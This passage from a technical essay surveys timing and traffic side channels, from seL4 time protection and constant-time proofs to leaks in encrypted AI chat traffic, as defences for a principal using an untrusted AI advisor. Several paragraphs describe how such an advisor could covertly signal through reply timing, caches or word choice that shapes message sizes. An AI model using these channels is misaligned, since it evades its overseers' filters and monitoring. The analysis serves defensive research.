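Security researchers define the absence of a leak by comparing two runs of a system. As Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, explain it, the runs start out identical except for the value of a secret. If an observer cannot tell the runs apart, no information flows from the secret to the observer. This property is called non-interference. For a verdict-only filter, it becomes:

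```
for all messages p and q:
    if the checker gives p and q the same verdict,
    then the principal observes the same thing in both cases
```

An ordinary proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the program leaks no information. In an example from Buckley and colleagues, a specification requires a random number generator to return some integer. A program that returns a secret number meets this specification but leaks the secret. Similarly, a specification that allows the filter to reply at any time within ten minutes also allows a filter that encodes a message in its reply time.

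Whether a program counts as leaking a secret depends on what the definition lets the observer see. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret eight-digit code and stops at the first wrong digit. An attacker who times the program can tell how many leading digits were right, and so needs at most 80 guesses instead of 100 million. Comparing all eight digits before answering removes this leak.

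Cryptographers use a stricter test, the constant-time leakage model. It assumes that the observer sees every branch the program takes and every memory address it uses, but not the values it computes. The program passes if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same record of branches and addresses. Despite the name, the running time may vary with public information, such as message length.

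Several tools can prove that a program passes. *The Last Mile* (2019) translates programs written in Jasmin, a language for fast cryptographic code, into EasyCrypt and adds a record of all branch conditions and memory addresses. EasyCrypt can work out which inputs must be the same for two runs to leave the same record, so the developer only has to check that those inputs are public. The tool ct-verif, from 2016, works on code that a compiler has already partly translated and optimised. It combines two copies of the program into one and checks that both copies always take the same branches and use the same addresses.

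A compiler can remove a programmer's protections against side channels, for example by replacing branch-free code with a branch. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) cites a 2019 proof by Barthe and colleagues that a C compiler preserves the constant-time property. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) lays the foundations for preserving a different guarantee, the security of the cryptography itself, from Jasmin source code to assembly.

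Constant-time code does not suit a proof checker, because the checker's branches depend on the proof at every step, whereas an encryption program can do the same work for every key. A principal who wants a one-bit filter therefore has to let the checker's running time vary and hide the variation by always replying after a fixed time, preferably with the checker on a machine that runs nothing else.

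### Hardware that breaks the model

The constant-time model is a simplified description of a processor, and three well-known attacks exploited behaviour that it leaves out:

| Attack | What the processor does |
|---|---|
| Spectre (2018) | It guesses which branch comes next and runs ahead. It cancels the results of a wrong guess, but traces of the memory it used stay in the cache. |
| Hertzbleed (2022) | It adjusts its clock speed to the power it draws, which depends on the values it computes. The same instructions can therefore take longer with different data. |
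| GoFetch (2024) | It looks for values in memory that resemble addresses and loads data from those addresses in advance, so secret values can affect the cache. |

Researchers used Hertzbleed and GoFetch to recover keys from cryptographic code written to be constant-time. The proofs about such code still hold, but only for an observer who sees only branches and memory addresses.

A stronger model, speculative constant-time, also records what the processor does after a wrong guess. The 2025 paper on ML-KEM lists a method for checking this property in assembly code as future work. The model covers attacks like Spectre but not Hertzbleed, where the leak comes from the values themselves. Each extension deals with a mechanism researchers already know about, and processor makers keep adding new mechanisms to make chips faster.

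### seL4 and time protection

An operating system has to prevent leaks between programs that its developers did not write. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of non-interference for the 8,830 lines of C in the seL4 kernel. They assume that all programs outside the kernel are malicious and work together, and that the attacker knows all the code. Under the theorem, no program can read or infer the contents of a partition, a closed-off part of the system, if the security policy keeps those contents secret from that program.

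The proof required no repairs to the kernel's code, but it showed that a secure configuration must forbid some features between partitions. The need for this was not always obvious. For example, one partition could sometimes notice that another had deleted an access right. Murray and colleagues also had to prevent devices from accessing memory directly, and they assumed a single processor.

The proof leaves out the detailed timing of the hardware. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) says seL4's verification "has no concept of time". Murray and colleagues themselves describe one timing channel. Each partition gets a fixed time slice, but it can overrun by calling the kernel just before the slice ends, which makes the next partition start late. If partitions switch 100 times a second and each delay signals one bit, this channel could carry 45,000 characters an hour. A kernel could close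 it by refusing calls near the end of a slice.

Caches provide another channel. A program that fills the cache with its own data can later measure which of that data is still there, which reveals what another program did in between. When this exposes an honest program's secrets by accident, it is a side channel. Buckley and colleagues study the worst case, in which a hostile program inside the protected partition sends the secret on purpose. An untrusted advisor is closer to this case because it may be the sender. Careful programming of honest code does not stop a program that leaks on purpose, so the operating system has to remove the channel.

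*Time Protection* (2018) proposed a way to do this and tested the design in seL4 on Arm and x86 processors. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the large caches. Whenever it switches partitions, it clears the small caches and other state stored inside the processor core. Clearing takes longer when there is more to clear, so the kernel always waits for the longest time it could take, which is the same remedy as Christiano's ten minutes.

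The tests showed that ordinary Arm and x86 chips store some state that no instruction can clear. According to Buckley and colleagues, other researchers later added an instruction, `fence.t`, to an open-source RISC-V processor. The instruction clears all such state and waits for a set minimum time. It eliminated all the known channels of this type on that processor and enlarged the chip design by only 0.4%.

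Buckley and colleagues then gave a conditional proof of time protection. Nobody can predict the exact sequence of memory accesses inside a modern processor, so the proof uses the set of all addresses that a partition might touch. If this set stays within the partition's share of memory, and the hardware clears what it is supposed to clear, no information leaks to other partitions through timing. In 2023 the team had not yet connected this result to the main seL4 proofs, which run to more than a million lines. The result also covers only one processor core and leaves out shared memory controllers and the connections between cores. A principal who runs the advisor on a separate computer avoids most of these problems without any proof.

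### Leaks from encrypted conversations

Timing and message size can also reveal the principal's side of a conversation to an outsider. Most AI services send their answers a few letters at a time, in encrypted messages whose length depends on the length of the text. Cloudflare's *AIサービスでトークン長のサイドチャネル攻撃を軽減する* (2024) shows a four-letter piece of text producing a message of length 95 and a two-letter piece producing one of length 93. Under ideal conditions, researchers at Ben-Gurion University could reconstruct 29% of an assistant's responses from these lengths and infer the topic of 55%. Cloudflare responded by adding a random amount of filler to each message.

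In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer can recognise a topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted messages. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one up to 100 times to 28 AI models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, trained classifiers on the recorded traffic, and tested the classifiers on phrasings they had not seen.

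Each classifier's score is its precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) averaged over all levels of recall (the share of conversations about the topic that it flags). The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, while guessing would score about 50%. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

McDonald and Bar Or also project what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 were about the topic. For 17 models, they estimate 100% precision at 20% recall, but this estimate is much less certain than it sounds. For several models, precision falls to 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test conversations would produce. A result of 100% therefore seems to mean only that there were no false alarms in those conversations. The true false-alarm rate could still be one in 780, which would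 give 13 false alarms for every conversation about the topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these projections. The attack clearly works, but the data don't show that it can pick out rare conversations without false alarms.

They tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, a model that was both vulnerable and hard to protect:

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
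| Random filler in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | more data; timing stays visible |
| Sending five pieces of text at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | text appears in larger chunks |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | two to three times the traffic |

Sending text in groups of five worked much better for most of the other models tested. By November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes. Other providers declined or did not respond.

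Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that the fix on its Azure service reduces the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. The score of 92.9% does not necessarily contradict this, because it comes from a test in which the topic was common. At this level of performance, an observer who scans millions of conversations for a rare topic would get mostly false alarms. Microsoft's claim is less convincing when the observer already suspects one person and has far fewer conversations to sort through. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found significant leakage in services that had already deployed filler and similar defences.

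An untrusted advisor could deliberately use the same channel to signal to someone watching the network, because its choice of words affects the sizes of the encrypted messages. This is an inference from the measurements, not a reported case.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured how much encrypted traffic reveals about which AI model is answering. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes 3.32 bits (log₂ 10). They estimate that 3.02 of these bits are revealed by the sizes of bursts, which are runs of consecutive messages in one direction. From the responses alone, a classifier could also identify which of six kinds of task a prompt contained with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing.

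They also recorded teams of AI agents working together on ten kinds of task. A classifier identified the task from the team's traffic about 85% of the time, and from a single agent's traffic 66% to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. Without message sizes, accuracy was between 54% and 59%, so adding filler to disguise those sizes would not be enough to hide what the agents were doing. Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy at recognising the model, but only from 93% to 70%.

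These results come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Pouryousef and colleagues ran open models on their own server, recorded the traffic at its source, and gave the classifier a fixed list of possible answers. Accuracy would probably be lower on a busy network with unknown models. A principal who runs a debate between AI systems should still assume that an observer may be able to recognise the judge model and the kind of question.

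Other work studies how information can leak between customers of the same AI service. To save work, a service may store its calculations for text it has recently processed. A prompt that begins with the same text then gets a faster answer, so one customer can test whether another has sent that text.

Random delays are a weak defence against this, because an attacker can repeat the measurement. Averaging 100 measurements reduces independent noise to a tenth. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) calculates that the delays have to be 9 to 16 times as long as the difference they hide to keep the attacker's advantage down to 0.1. In the cases it examines, this adds an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to each response. Against a better attacker, the delays have to be 38 times as long as the difference.

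*Mirage* (2026) instead delays fast answers until they take as long as slow ones. It sets the delay to match the time within which 97% of slow answers finish, because methods with less overhead left differences that an attacker could exploit. It also releases suspicious requests in groups, so their order reveals nothing. Customers whose requests trigger the defence lose the speed that stored calculations would have given them.

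Defences for network traffic seldom come with a proof. *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) notes that one popular method of adding fake traffic failed against a later attack. The system NetShaper has a guarantee based on differential privacy. Roughly, whatever an observer sees is at most e^ε times as likely under one secret as under another. With ε = 0.1, this factor is only 1.11. But ε adds up over repeated use, so after 100 rounds the bound is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing.

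Sending messages of a fixed size at fixed intervals gives much stronger protection. McDonald and Bar Or reject this for chat services because it slows the text and wastes bandwidth, but these drawbacks are minor for a protocol with few, short messages. At one message per second, the prover's side of a sum-check over 30 variables takes half a minute. Someone watching the network would see the same traffic for every claim of that size, as long as both sides keep sending filler to the end after a rejection.
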